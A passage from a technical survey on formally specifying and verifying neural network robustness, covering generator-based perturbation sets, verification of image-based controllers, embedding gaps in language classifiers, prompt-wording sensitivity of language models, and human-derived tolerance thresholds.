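|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 67.0% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| On corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| On random images from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| On the worst images from the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

The classifier trained on corrupted images does well on average but fails badly in the worst case. Some of those failures may come from unrealistic images, because the generator can blend fog into blur and blur into pixelation, and the worst code may give a mixture that no weather or camera produces. The last two classifiers also have an advantage because they were trained on the same set that the test draws from. A fairer comparison uses three corruptions that were absent from all the training. On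 these, training on the worst images from the learned set gave 89.9% accuracy, against 85.0% for training on the corrupted images.

### Proofs through a generator

A search can miss the worst code. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) instead tried to prove that no code within the radius causes an error. They trained generators with Wong and Kolter's method, connected each one to a classifier and gave the combined network to Marabou, the verifier that Paterson and colleagues used for haze.

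The obstacle was the generator's last layer. Marabou handles a ReLU unit exactly by splitting it into two linear cases. Image generators usually end in sigmoid units, which use $1/(1+e^{-v})$ to turn any number $v$ into a pixel value between 0 and 1. A sigmoid is curved, so no finite set of linear cases reproduces it exactly, and a generator of CIFAR-10 images needs 3,072 sigmoid units.

Earlier verifiers enclosed each curve between straight lines and gave up if the enclosure was too loose. Wu and colleagues tighten it only where a failed proof shows the need. Take a unit whose input $v$ ranges from 0 to 4:

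1. The curve rises from 0.50 to 0.98. A straight line between its ends serves as a lower bound. At $v=2$ this line is at 0.74, although the true value is 0.88.
2. Marabou looks for a failure that the bounds allow. Suppose it finds one with $v=2$ and a pixel value of 0.75. The generator cannot produce that combination, so the counterexample is spurious.
3. The program replaces the lower line with two shorter ones that meet on the curve at $v=2$. This excludes the spurious counterexample and also tightens the bound nearby. At $v=1$, for instance, it rises from 0.62 to 0.69.
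4. Marabou tries again, until it completes the proof, finds a real counterexample or runs out of time.

The program adds at most 30 such bounds in the first round and doubles the limit in each later one. Adding fine-grained bounds everywhere at the start made verification much slower. The gain from refinement was modest. For one pair of networks and simulated fog on CIFAR-10, it raised the average radius that Wu and colleagues could prove from 0.273 to 0.287, but also increased the average time from 34 to 141 seconds.

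The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images they could prove robust within 20 minutes each.

| Learned change | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST, shear (slanting the digit) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

These radii are small relative to the range of changes the generator typically produces. They are measured in standard deviations predicted by the prior network, and only 38% of a normal distribution lies within half a standard deviation of its mean. The share is even smaller if the code has more than one dimension. Even the 11 successful proofs for fog at a radius of 0.5 therefore don't cover most of the fog that the generator typically produces.

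Despite the paper's title, that fog is also synthetic. The training images came from code adapted from Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark, and Agnihotri and colleagues found that performance in such fog only weakly predicts performance in real fog. A generator trained on a program's output can at best reproduce the program. For fog or brightness, where the program's rule is known, an engineer might do better to verify the rule directly. Wu and colleagues show that a verifier can work through a learned generator, which would be valuable if the generator were trained on photographs of changes that have no rule.

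Wu and colleagues' proofs also revealed a difference between two MNIST classifiers that random sampling missed. The two had almost the same accuracy on digits drawn from the learned set for shear (78.7% and 79.5%), but at a radius of 0.1, the team proved the first robust on 37.0% of the images it tried and the second on 73.8%.

### Generators in place of cameras

A generator can also start from a physical description instead of a photograph. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) does this for a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft using pictures from a camera on its wing. The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and a two-number latent code, and produces a greyscale picture of 8 by 16 pixels. Joining it to the controller gives a network with four inputs instead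 of 128. A verifier can then divide the range of positions and headings into cells, which would be impractical with the ranges of all 128 pixels.

The researchers trained a large convolutional generator on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator, all taken along the same 200 metres of runway. They then trained a smaller network, with four layers of 256 units, to imitate it, because most verifiers could not handle the large one. With the small generator in place of the camera, they proved that an aircraft starting anywhere across the runway's width, with a heading error of less than 10°, would be near the centre within 16 seconds.

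In the initial results, codes near the edge of the permitted range often gave flawed pictures. Katz and colleagues therefore cut the range of each number from ±1 to ±0.8, which removed 36% of the codes. This was a reasonable fix and hardly affected how well the generator matched the training pictures. However, the researchers chose the final perturbation set after seeing verification results, and an engineer under pressure to produce a proof could abuse this approach.

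In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) applied the method to a car that must brake behind a stopped vehicle. They acknowledge that nobody can state mathematically which images show a car 5 metres ahead, so they substitute the images that a particular generator can produce for that distance. The generator's latent code has four numbers, each limited to ±0.01. Optics does not determine whether ±0.01 or ±0.8 is the right limit, or which lighting and weather either one covers.

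Two recent papers respond to this problem in opposite ways. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) remove the random code from the generator. They argue that limits on the code have no physical meaning, so an engineer has to set them cautiously wide, which forces the verifier to consider pictures that the camera would never take. Their generator produces one picture for each physical state. Across four simulated control tasks, the verifier's bounds on how safely the system behaves were between 1.9 and 69 times narrower than with a generator that uses random codes. But a generator that produces only one picture of a car 30 metres ahead cannot represent both a clear day and a hazy one, so it does not help with the haze requirement.

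Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, keep the code but give each of its numbers a physical meaning. They render pictures in a simulator, record the conditions (such as the lighting) under which they rendered each one, and train the generator to reproduce the picture from the state and those conditions. A box of codes is then a box of conditions that an engineer can read. The conditions act on the picture by rescaling and shifting whole channels of the image or of the network's internal features:

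$$h \;\to\; (1+\gamma(z))\,h+\beta(z)$$

Uniform haze has exactly this form because it scales down every pixel value by the same factor and adds a constant. Haze that thickens with distance would need different factors for near and far objects, and the generator could produce those only through its internal features.

This generator was more accurate on held-out pictures than earlier generators with up to 130 times as many parameters. The verification procedure of Akinwande and colleagues settles a starting condition by either proving safety or finding a collision. On the braking task with grey pictures and the older generator, it settled every starting condition, including the 38% that the best earlier verifier had left undecided. With colour pictures and the new generator, it settled more than 80%.

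All of these generators are far smaller than the diffusion models that produce the most realistic synthetic photographs. A diffusion model generates an image by running a large network many times, and a verifier would have to bound every run. Cai and colleagues name the growing size of generative models as an unsolved problem for their approach. For now, an engineer who wants a proof has to use a generator that produces less realistic images.

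### How good is the generator?

The central objection to all this work is that the guarantee is only as good as the generator, and the researchers themselves accept it. For the vehicle's camera, let the generator take the distance $d$ to the car ahead, with codes from a region $Z$. The assumption about the environment becomes

$$E:\quad \text{for every such } s \text{ and } h \text{ there is a } z \text{ in } Z \text{ with } \|C(s,h)-g(d,z)\|\le\eta$$

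This no longer requires a clear photograph of nearly the same road, but the codes must now account for every road, car and state of the haze.

A generator can draw pictures that no camera would take, or miss pictures that a camera would take. Extra pictures make the proof harder and may produce false alarms. Missing pictures are much more dangerous because they make the proof easier by leaving out real cases. When Katz and colleagues trained their small generator differently, it drew the runway almost exclusively as it looks between the painted dashes of the centreline. A proof with that generator would have been mathematically sound but would not have covered the dashes.

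Wu and colleagues reply that people can inspect each counterexample and decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. They compare this to industrial practice, where verification teams revise their specifications with the engineers who build the product. People can use this process to remove pictures that should not be in the set, but it is less useful for finding missing ones, because a successful proof produces no counterexample to inspect.

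**Held-out coverage checks.** An engineer can check for real changes that the generator misses by taking a real changed image and finding the closest image the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues did this with a verifier, which gives the exact distance, but they used training images, on which a generator should do well. Wong and Kolter used test images and report an average error of 0.005 for corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

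If this 0.005 is a mean squared error on pixel values from 0 to 1, the example distance they give, it corresponds to a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{0.005\times3072}\approx3.9$ for a thumbnail. In the experiments of Kireev and colleagues, the mildest simulated fog changed a thumbnail by a distance of 2.8 on average. The generator's remaining error can therefore be larger than the effect of light fog.

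The average can also hide the loss of a small object, such as the distant car that covers 120 of the camera's 65,536 pixels and differs from the road by 0.3 at each of them. A generator that left this car out of every picture but got everything else right would have a mean squared error of $120\times0.3^2/65{,}536\approx0.00016$, about one-thirtieth that of Wong and Kolter's generator.

Geng and colleagues reduce this problem by covering patches of a picture and recording how much the controller's action changes. They then train the generator to be most accurate where the action changes most. If the controller doesn't already react to a distant car, this training puts no extra weight on drawing the car accurately, so the safety team would have to mark the important pixels itself.

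A method called conformal prediction can bound the generator's error on the next picture, for which the average error is a poor guide. Suppose the engineer measures the generator's error on 99 held-out pairs. If the next pair comes from the same source, each of the 100 pairs is equally likely to have the largest error, so the chance that the new pair's error exceeds the other 99 is at most 1%. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies this reasoning to learned components, including a model of a robot's motion.

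For an image generator, the largest of the 99 errors could serve as $\eta$, the radius of a norm ball around every generated picture, as with the haze formula. The guarantee would then hold for 99% of new pictures rather than all of them, which a safety team might accept. It is harder to ensure that the new pictures come from the same source as the measured pairs. Pairs photographed on one coastal road in autumn give no such bound for a mountain road in winter. Errors near 3.9 would also make the norm balls so large that they would bring back all the difficulties the generator was meant to avoid.

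Wong and Kolter also trained a generator on photographs of about a thousand real scenes, each under 25 different lighting conditions. This application fits their method's purpose best, because nobody has a short formula for how a lamp changes the look of an arbitrary room. The generator's average error on test scenes was 0.006. They then trained networks to label the materials in each picture.

| Training | Accuracy under recorded lighting | Worst code within a radius of 17 |
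|---|---|---|
| On the recorded photographs | 45.2% | 27.1% |
| On the worst images from the learned set | 41.7% | 35.4% |

Training on the learned set improved worst-case accuracy under lighting produced by the generator, but reduced accuracy by 3.5 points under lighting recorded by a camera. A developer might accept that loss if the generator's worst lighting can occur in practice, but if that lighting is an artefact, the loss brings no benefit.

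Real pairs are harder to obtain for haze, because traffic, shadows and clouds move before the air clears. The manufacturer would have to photograph parked cars for months beside a visibility meter. The meter readings would also give the generator a code in metres of visibility, like the one Akinwande and colleagues obtained from their simulator. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such data may be costly, but think safety-critical uses may justify it. If the same photographs showed that the distance-based haze formula was accurate enough, the generator would be unnecessary for haze. A learned set is more useful for drops on the lens or dirty slush on a number plate, for which there is no good formula.

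### Regions found inside the network

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* derives the perturbation set from the classifier itself, using neural activation patterns. Images of the same class tend to switch many of the same ReLU units on and off. A pattern lists some units that must be on and others that must be off, and allows the rest to be either.

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* finds the pattern for the digit 0 by counting how often each unit is on across the training images of 0. With a threshold of 0.99, a unit that is on for at least 99% of those images joins the "on" list, and a unit on for at most 1% joins the "off" list. A lower threshold puts more units on the lists, so fewer images match the whole pattern. The totals below combine the results for all ten digits on the 10,000 MNIST test images.

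| Threshold | Test images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases in which an image follows another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

A verifier can then try to prove that every input matching the pattern for 0 gets the label 0. The paper reports that a verified pattern can cover up to 84% of test images, whereas norm balls around the training images covered none. The 84% matches the result for the digit 1 at a threshold of 0.99 (959 of 1,135 images). Across all ten digits, coverage at that threshold is 78%. This is still a large improvement over norm balls, because the proof covers images that nobody had collected when the researchers defined the region.

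However, a region found in the model probably cannot express a requirement on the model. For example, the two-pixel classifier could have one ReLU unit that computes $\max(0,\ p_1-p_2-0.35)$ and report "car" whenever the unit is on. The activation pattern for "car" is then that the unit is on, and a verifier can immediately prove that every image with this pattern gets the label "car". Haze with a density above 0.5 switches the unit off, so the classifier misses the car. The proof still holds because the hazy image is outside the region it covers.

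The same difficulty arises when the verifier checks only the inputs in a norm ball that also follow the pattern. The paper reports radii up to ten times larger on CIFAR-10 with this combination, and presents the region's focus on valid inputs instead of adversarial examples as an advantage. But inputs that cause errors often do so by disturbing the network's usual activations. If haze also disturbs them, the pattern excludes the hazy images that the classifier gets wrong.

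In one of the paper's examples, a test image labeled 7 follows the verified pattern for the digit 1. The researchers present this as evidence that the data can be wrong, and they may be right about that image. But the proof establishes only that the network classifies such images consistently, not that it classifies them correctly. A network that had learned to overlook distant cars could have an equally consistent pattern for "empty road".

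The safety team would need photographs of cars in haze to find out how many such pictures follow the pattern for "car". With those photographs, the team could just run the classifier on them and count the cars it missed.

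## What takes the place of a small change when the input is language?

Sentences form a discrete set, with no word halfway between "robot" and "human", so they have no obvious counterpart to the norm ball that covers slight changes in pixel brightness. Researchers usually convert each sentence into a list of numbers and verify a region around that list. Most points in the region correspond to no sentence, and some sentences inside it may have a different meaning from the original.

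### The embedding gap

Suppose a chatbot must admit to being a machine whenever a user asks. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, take this requirement from proposed legislation. People can ask in many ways, such as "Are you a Robot?" or "Am I speaking with a person?". A small classifier could check each message for such questions and trigger a truthful reply when it finds one.

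An engineer could measure changes to the text itself. The Levenshtein distance counts the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another, and *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) uses it to limit how much the text may change. This suits typing errors but is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. "I can now feel my leg" is one letter away from "I can not feel my leg", while the two questions about the chatbot are at least 12 edits apart.

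Casadio and colleagues use embeddings instead. An embedding model $e$ turns a sentence $s$ into a vector $e(s)$, and a classifier $f$ labels the vector. Training tends to make $e$ give nearby vectors to sentences with similar meanings. But most vectors don't correspond to any sentence, so nobody can translate a region of vectors back into text. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap, a term they also use for other mismatches that $e$ introduces, such as nearby vectors for sentences with different meanings.

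Failures are harder to interpret for text than for images because an embedding vector that the classifier gets wrong may not correspond to any sentence. With images, an engineer can display any array in a norm ball and look at it, even if it shows only speckle.

A successful proof can also be misleading, because the region it covers may include sentences with a different meaning. Suppose a verifier proves that the classifier labels every vector in a region around "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as a question about the chatbot's identity. Vicuna, an early open chatbot, rephrased this message as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which isn't a question about the chatbot's identity. If the vector of the new sentence also lies in the region, the classifier is guaranteed to mislabel it.

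### Regions built from altered sentences

Casadio and colleagues build each region from variants of a real sentence:

1. A program generates the variants. Some have a wrong character ("Are you a ronot?"), and others have a missing, repeated or misplaced word ("Can u tell me if you are chatbot a?"). For changes to a whole sentence, a language model rewrites it, for example from "How long will I be contagious?" to "Will I be contagious for long?".
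2. The embedding model converts the original and its variants into vectors $v_1,\dots,v_q$. In the main experiments the classifier receives 30 numbers per sentence.
3. A box encloses the vectors. In each dimension $j$ it runs from the smallest value to the largest:

$$H=\{\,x:\ \min_i v_{ij}\le x_j\le\max_i v_{ij}\ \text{ for every } j\,\}$$

4. Adversarial training uses the worst point in each box instead of the worst point in a norm ball.
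5. A verifier tries to prove that every point in the box gets the right label.

Before drawing the boxes, the researchers rotate the coordinate axes to follow the directions in which the vectors vary most. If the vectors lie along a diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), an ordinary box is a square with two empty corners, while a rotated one is a thin strip. A convex hull, the tightest convex shape around the vectors, would fit better, but computing one takes too long when the vectors have many dimensions.

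### Verifiability and generalisability

*Verifiability* is the percentage of regions for which the verifier completes a proof. It can reach 100% even if the regions contain no sentence except the originals. Casadio and colleagues therefore add *generalisability*, the percentage of new variants whose vectors fall inside the regions. If $V$ is the set of those vectors and $S_1,\dots,S_l$ are the regions, it is

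$$G=\frac{|V\cap(S_1\cup\dots\cup S_l)|}{|V|}$$

They tested both measures on 3,400 questions about a chatbot's identity and 989 medical questions, which a chatbot should recognise to avoid giving harmful advice. The table shows the results for a classifier trained without adversarial training and verified with ERAN, which is fast but can fail to prove true properties. Each cube is an $\ell_\infty$ norm ball around one embedded sentence.

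| Region | Identity: regions proven | Identity: new variants inside | Medical: regions proven | Medical: new variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, $\varepsilon=0.005$ | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes, $\varepsilon=0.05$ | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Boxes around altered sentences | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| One large box for the whole class | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

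The smallest cubes are easy to verify but nearly useless, since only 10 of 11,209 new medical variants fall inside them. Larger cubes contain many more variants, but the verifier can prove very little about them. Boxes around altered sentences give a better compromise. (For the identity questions, the variants in these boxes have word-level changes. For the medical questions, they are rewrites by a language model called Polyjuice.)

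Some of the proofs failed because ERAN's bounds are loose. Marabou, a complete verifier, proved 37.96% of the larger medical cubes, while ERAN proved 5.00%. Marabou also proved 61.57% of the medical boxes and 11.69% of the identity boxes.

Adversarial training inside boxes of the same kind raised Marabou's figures to 82.24% for the medical boxes and 45.12% for the identity boxes. Adding the Polyjuice rewrites to the training data instead lowered the medical figure to 38.22%. Casadio and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the altered sentences makes the adversarial training effective. The medical results support this more clearly than the identity results. Adversarial training on plain cubes reached 66.22% for the medical questions, about 16 points less than training inside the boxes, and 41.93% for the identity questions, about 3 points less.

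The generalisability figures count variants inside every region, including regions without a proof. If the variants were spread evenly over the boxes, and each lay in only one, about 22% of the identity variants and 24% of the medical ones would lie in a box that Marabou had verified after training. That is still far more than the smallest cubes contain.

The new variants were also made from the same sentences as the boxes, using many of the same editing rules. For the identity questions, they include only character and word changes, not full rephrasings. The 47.67% figure therefore does not mean that the boxes contain nearly half the ways people might ask. To estimate that share, the company would need to collect questions from people who had never seen the originals and count how many fall inside the boxes.

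### Embedding error

A verified region has an *embedding error* when it contains the vector of a sentence that belongs to another class. Casadio and colleagues want researchers to report this error alongside verifiability and generalisability. They say it can arise when the embedding model places unrelated sentences close together, or when the program that generates variants changes a sentence's meaning. For example, adding a negation turns "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee", so they left negation out for the medical questions. Vicuna changed "How long will I be contagious?" to "How many years will I be contagious?", which is still a medical question but not quite the same one.

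The harm from an embedding error depends on what the classifier controls. An error in a region for identity questions makes the chatbot say it is a machine when nobody asked, which is a nuisance. In a region that a company has certified as safe, such an error could let a dangerous request through. Casadio and colleagues accept false alarms to avoid missing questions, and verify only the regions around the sentences they want to catch.

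When trained on boxes built from all three kinds of change, the classifier caught 95% of altered identity questions, up from 72%, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 95% to 81%. With a much larger embedding model, the trained classifier caught 99%, but only 58% of its alarms were correct. The company therefore needs to test ordinary messages that should not trigger the reply, just as the safety team needs hazy pictures of empty roads.

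### From a readable property to a verifiable one

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) uses "embedding gap" more broadly. People state a property in terms of meaningful quantities, such as speeds or the positions of switches, but a verifier accepts only conditions on lists of real numbers, so someone has to translate between the two.

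They describe a program $p$ that uses a network $f$. An embedding function $e$ prepares the network's input, and an unembedding function $u$ turns its output back into something meaningful. To prove that the whole program has a property $\Psi$, they divide the work into three statements:

$$\Xi(f)$$
$$\text{for every } g:\quad \Xi(g)\Rightarrow\Phi(u\circ g\circ e)$$
$$\text{for every } h:\quad \Phi(h)\Rightarrow\Psi(p(h))$$

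For the vehicle's camera, $\Psi$ might be that the vehicle stops before it reaches the car ahead. $\Phi$ would then be that the camera component reports a car in every relevant image, and $\Xi$ would be that "car" gets the highest score for every array within certain intervals. A network verifier proves only $\Xi(f)$. The other two lines have to connect this result to images and then to braking, and the last one also depends on Jackson's assumptions about the environment.

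Suppose a network receives a switch's two values, "Yes" and "No", as 0 and 1. An exact specification allows only those two numbers, but each switch restricted this way adds to the verifier's work, and 20 switches have more than a million combinations. Engineers therefore usually allow the whole interval from 0 to 1. The verifier may then find a failure at 0.97, which doesn't correspond to any position of the switch.

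The language engineers use to write these conditions makes mistakes hard to notice. VNN-LIB, the standard format for verification competitions, has no way to define a concept once and reuse it. Cordeiro and colleagues give an example in which the one-line formula for local robustness takes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB for an image classifier. They describe a newer language, Vehicle, in which the engineer writes the property in meaningful terms, together with $e$ and $u$, and a compiler produces the low-level queries. Of the eight tools they compare, only Vehicle addresses the embedding gap.

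This works well if $e$ is a known formula, such as a conversion from kilometres per hour to a number between 0 and 1. For the chatbot, $e$ is a network with at least 22 million learned parameters, and $\Phi$ would need a formal definition of "asks whether the chatbot is human". Cordeiro and colleagues acknowledge that even their ideal programming language would not solve the underlying translation problem. But engineers would have to state each conversion explicitly, which would show other people where to look for an error.

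When a language model writes the formal property, its output can again depend on how the request is worded. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) tested two models on translating paraphrased mathematical statements into formal languages. The paraphrases affected both whether the output was valid code and whether it kept the original meaning.

### Language models and rewording

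Earlier research found that language models were very sensitive to wording. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), Sclar and colleagues in 2024 measured accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between equivalent prompt formats. More recent tests often find much smaller effects, but the result depends on the type of change and what researchers measure.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from six multiple-choice tests without changing the correct answers. Their word-level changes include typos, extra spaces and missing minor words. Padding adds spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt. For each group of changes, the table gives the accuracy lost to the most damaging change, in percentage points, averaged over the tests.

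| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 5.66 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 7.49 | 6.65 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 9.42 | 21.61 | 0.00 |

For most of these models, typos and similar damage did more harm than paraphrasing the whole question. But GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that it may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. Hurried users may both rephrase a question and misspell it. Combining two changes cut the accuracy of a small Qwen model on one test by up to about 45%. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step improved its accuracy, but word-level changes still lowered that accuracy by an average of 2.38 points, compared with 2.79 without step-by-step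 reasoning.

Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They split its variance into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=V_{\text{item}}+V_{\text{prompt}}$$

Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all four wordings and another in only two of four. Then $V_{\text{item}}=0.0625$ and $V_{\text{prompt}}=0.125$, so wording accounts for two thirds of the variance, although it affected only one question. The measured share was more than 25% for the commercial models and about half for most of the open ones. These figures are upper limits, because each version ran only once and a model may answer differently by chance. The share can also be high because nearly all the questions are easy for a model.

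A small average loss can still be systematic. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), 28 of 34 models did worse on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, than on the originals. Five stayed within the range of scores that the paraphrases produced, and one improved. The models may have seen the original questions during training, and if so, part of the loss would come from losing the familiar wording rather than from a general difficulty with paraphrases.

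Tests of behaviour give mixed results too. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) challenged four models' positions using three phrasings of each of 90 prompts. The models were only moderately consistent across phrasings in whether they held their positions. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which measures how often models put a scenario's subject first, found no statistically reliable shift in that rate in four models across 262 paraphrased prompts. It cautions that other rewordings might have an effect. The rate can also stay the same while individual answers change in opposite directions.

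For the chatbot requirement, the worst wording matters more than the average one. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) points out that researchers usually choose paraphrases for variety and similarity of meaning, without looking for those most likely to cause an error. A good score on these paraphrases therefore gives limited assurance about untested wordings. In *RoParQ* (2025), fine-tuning on paraphrases made small models about as consistent as larger ones, but this result also comes from tests and doesn't guarantee consistency for every wording.

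### What researchers can certify

The first difficulty in proving robustness to synonyms is the number of combinations. If each of 20 words has five acceptable substitutes, the sentence has $6^{20}$ versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) describes checking them one by one as computationally infeasible. A verifier can instead draw a box around the vectors of each word and its substitutes, then pass the 20 boxes through the network together. This covers every combination, but also countless vectors that match no word.

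Casadio and colleagues list the approximate sizes of the models in earlier work. The table groups them by method.

| Method | Permitted changes | Model parameters | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes around altered sentences | Characters, words, sentences | 10,000 | Certain |
| Interval bounds | Mostly word substitution or deletion | 100,000 | Certain |
| Tighter bounds for transformers | Norm balls around word embeddings | 1 million | Certain |
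| Randomised smoothing | Mostly word changes | 100,000 to 1 billion | Probabilistic |

The 10,000 parameters in the first row belong to the classifier alone. The proof starts from the vectors and does not cover the much larger embedding model that produces them. Nearly all the work in the table concerns text classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The permitted substitutions may also change the right answer, since replacing "good" with "best" can affect whether one sentence follows from another.

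Randomised smoothing scales to the largest models, but in the work that Casadio and colleagues list, each vote typically needs 5,000 or more altered copies of a text. This takes a lot of computation if a large language model has to process every copy. *CluCERT* (2025) reduces the computation by choosing synonyms using a dictionary and embedding similarities instead of asking a language model for them. It also removes less informative words and then calculates the certificate for the shortened text, so the guarantee is useful only if the removal step keeps words such as "not".

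Certificates for classification do not carry over easily to generated text. A classifier produces one label, but a chatbot produces a sequence in which each word affects the probabilities of all the later ones. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) notes that a changed word may be harmless, so requiring identical output is too strict. Its certificates limit the effect of changes to the training data but do not cover rewording by a user. For the disclosure requirement, a company could verify a small classifier that triggers a fixed reply, but it would still have to rely on tests for anything the language model writes.

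## How large a change must the system tolerate?

A haze formula or a trained generator describes a kind of change, but someone still has to decide how much of it the system must tolerate. Researchers have proposed two ways to set this limit. Some measure how much change people can tolerate and require the model to tolerate at least as much. Others work out how large an error the whole system can tolerate without causing harm.

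### Human performance as the limit

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the model's either. To decide which kinds of change matter, they started from CV-HAZOP, a checklist of hazards in computer vision. It lists what could go wrong with each property, such as the camera's focus (entry 1018), at each stage from the light source through the air to the object, the camera and the algorithm. They removed entries about algorithms, timing and the number of cameras, because editing a single image cannot represent them, and kept 954 of the 1,470 entries.

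They then took 50 image-editing programs from two software collections, one of them ImageNet-C, and found that 45 corresponded to a hazard on the list. Of these, 31 could vary the strength of their effect continuously. The experiments used eight, each for a different hazard, and did not include fog. The eight were colour shifts (RGB), contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise. Matching a hazard on the list does not show that a program's output is realistic.

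The settings of these programs do not give a common scale. Brightening a dark picture can make a car easier to see, while brightening a pale one can hide it. Hu and colleagues therefore measure the visual change between an original $x$ and an altered image $x'$ with two existing scores of image quality. VSNR is infinite when people should not be able to see the change. VIF estimates how much of the original's visual information survives, with 1 for no loss and more than 1 for an improvement. The visual change is

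$$\Delta_v(x,x')=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if VSNR}=\infty\ \text{or VIF}>1\\ 1-\mathrm{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A visual change of 0.84 therefore means that, by this estimate, 16% of the information remains.

Such scores need to be checked against human judgments. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, an earlier position paper by Hu, Salay and colleagues, used VSNR alone to set the limit for noise in a street photograph. Under that limit, Gaussian noise with a variance of up to 0.067 counted as invisible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a standard deviation of 0.26, about a quarter of the full range, which almost anyone would notice. Much weaker noise, with a variance of 0.001, made the object detector YOLO v4 mistake a sign for a traffic light.

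The 2022 paper states two requirements. Let $m$ be the model's accuracy, and let $s$ be the share of altered images that get the same label as their originals. The model must satisfy

$$\text{correctness-preservation:}\quad m(\text{altered images with }\Delta_v\le t_c)\ \ge\ m(\text{originals})$$

$$\text{prediction-preservation:}\quad s(\text{altered images with }\Delta_v\le t_p)\ \ge\ s(\text{altered images with }\Delta_v\le\epsilon)$$

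The limits $t_c$ and $t_p$ come from experiments with people. The small number $\epsilon$ defines the mildest changes, which are used instead of the unchanged originals because comparing each original with itself would always give a perfect score. A developer can check prediction-preservation on unlabelled pictures.

In the paper's example, ResNet50 meets one requirement and fails the other. It labels one of three original pictures and two of six brightened versions correctly. Its accuracy is one third in both cases, so it preserves correctness. It does not preserve its predictions, because it keeps its original label on only five of the six brightened versions, compared with all three of the mildest versions.

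Both requirements are about averages, so one counterexample does not violate them. The averages also depend on how often the test includes each strength of change. Hu and colleagues draw each program's settings uniformly but acknowledge that the right frequencies depend on where the system will operate.

### Two hundred milliseconds

About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern to limit further processing in the brain. They then chose "car" or "not car". Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. For each of the eight programs, the researchers sampled 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet photographs and had five people label every image. This gave 40,000 answers for altered images and 40,000 for originals.

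To find $t_c$, they sorted the pairs by visual change, smoothed the results and used a statistical test to locate the point where people's accuracy falls significantly below their accuracy on the originals. They found $t_p$ the same way, using agreement with the answers for the originals instead of accuracy. A smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 thumbnails covered four of the programs.

| Change | Photographs: $t_c$ | Photographs: $t_p$ | Thumbnails: $t_c$ | Thumbnails: $t_p$ |
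|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour shift (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

When frost is added to photographs, a model must remain as accurate as it is on the originals for visual changes up to 0.84, and must give the same labels as on the originals for changes up to 0.91. Both limits are far larger than the barely visible changes in a typical norm ball.

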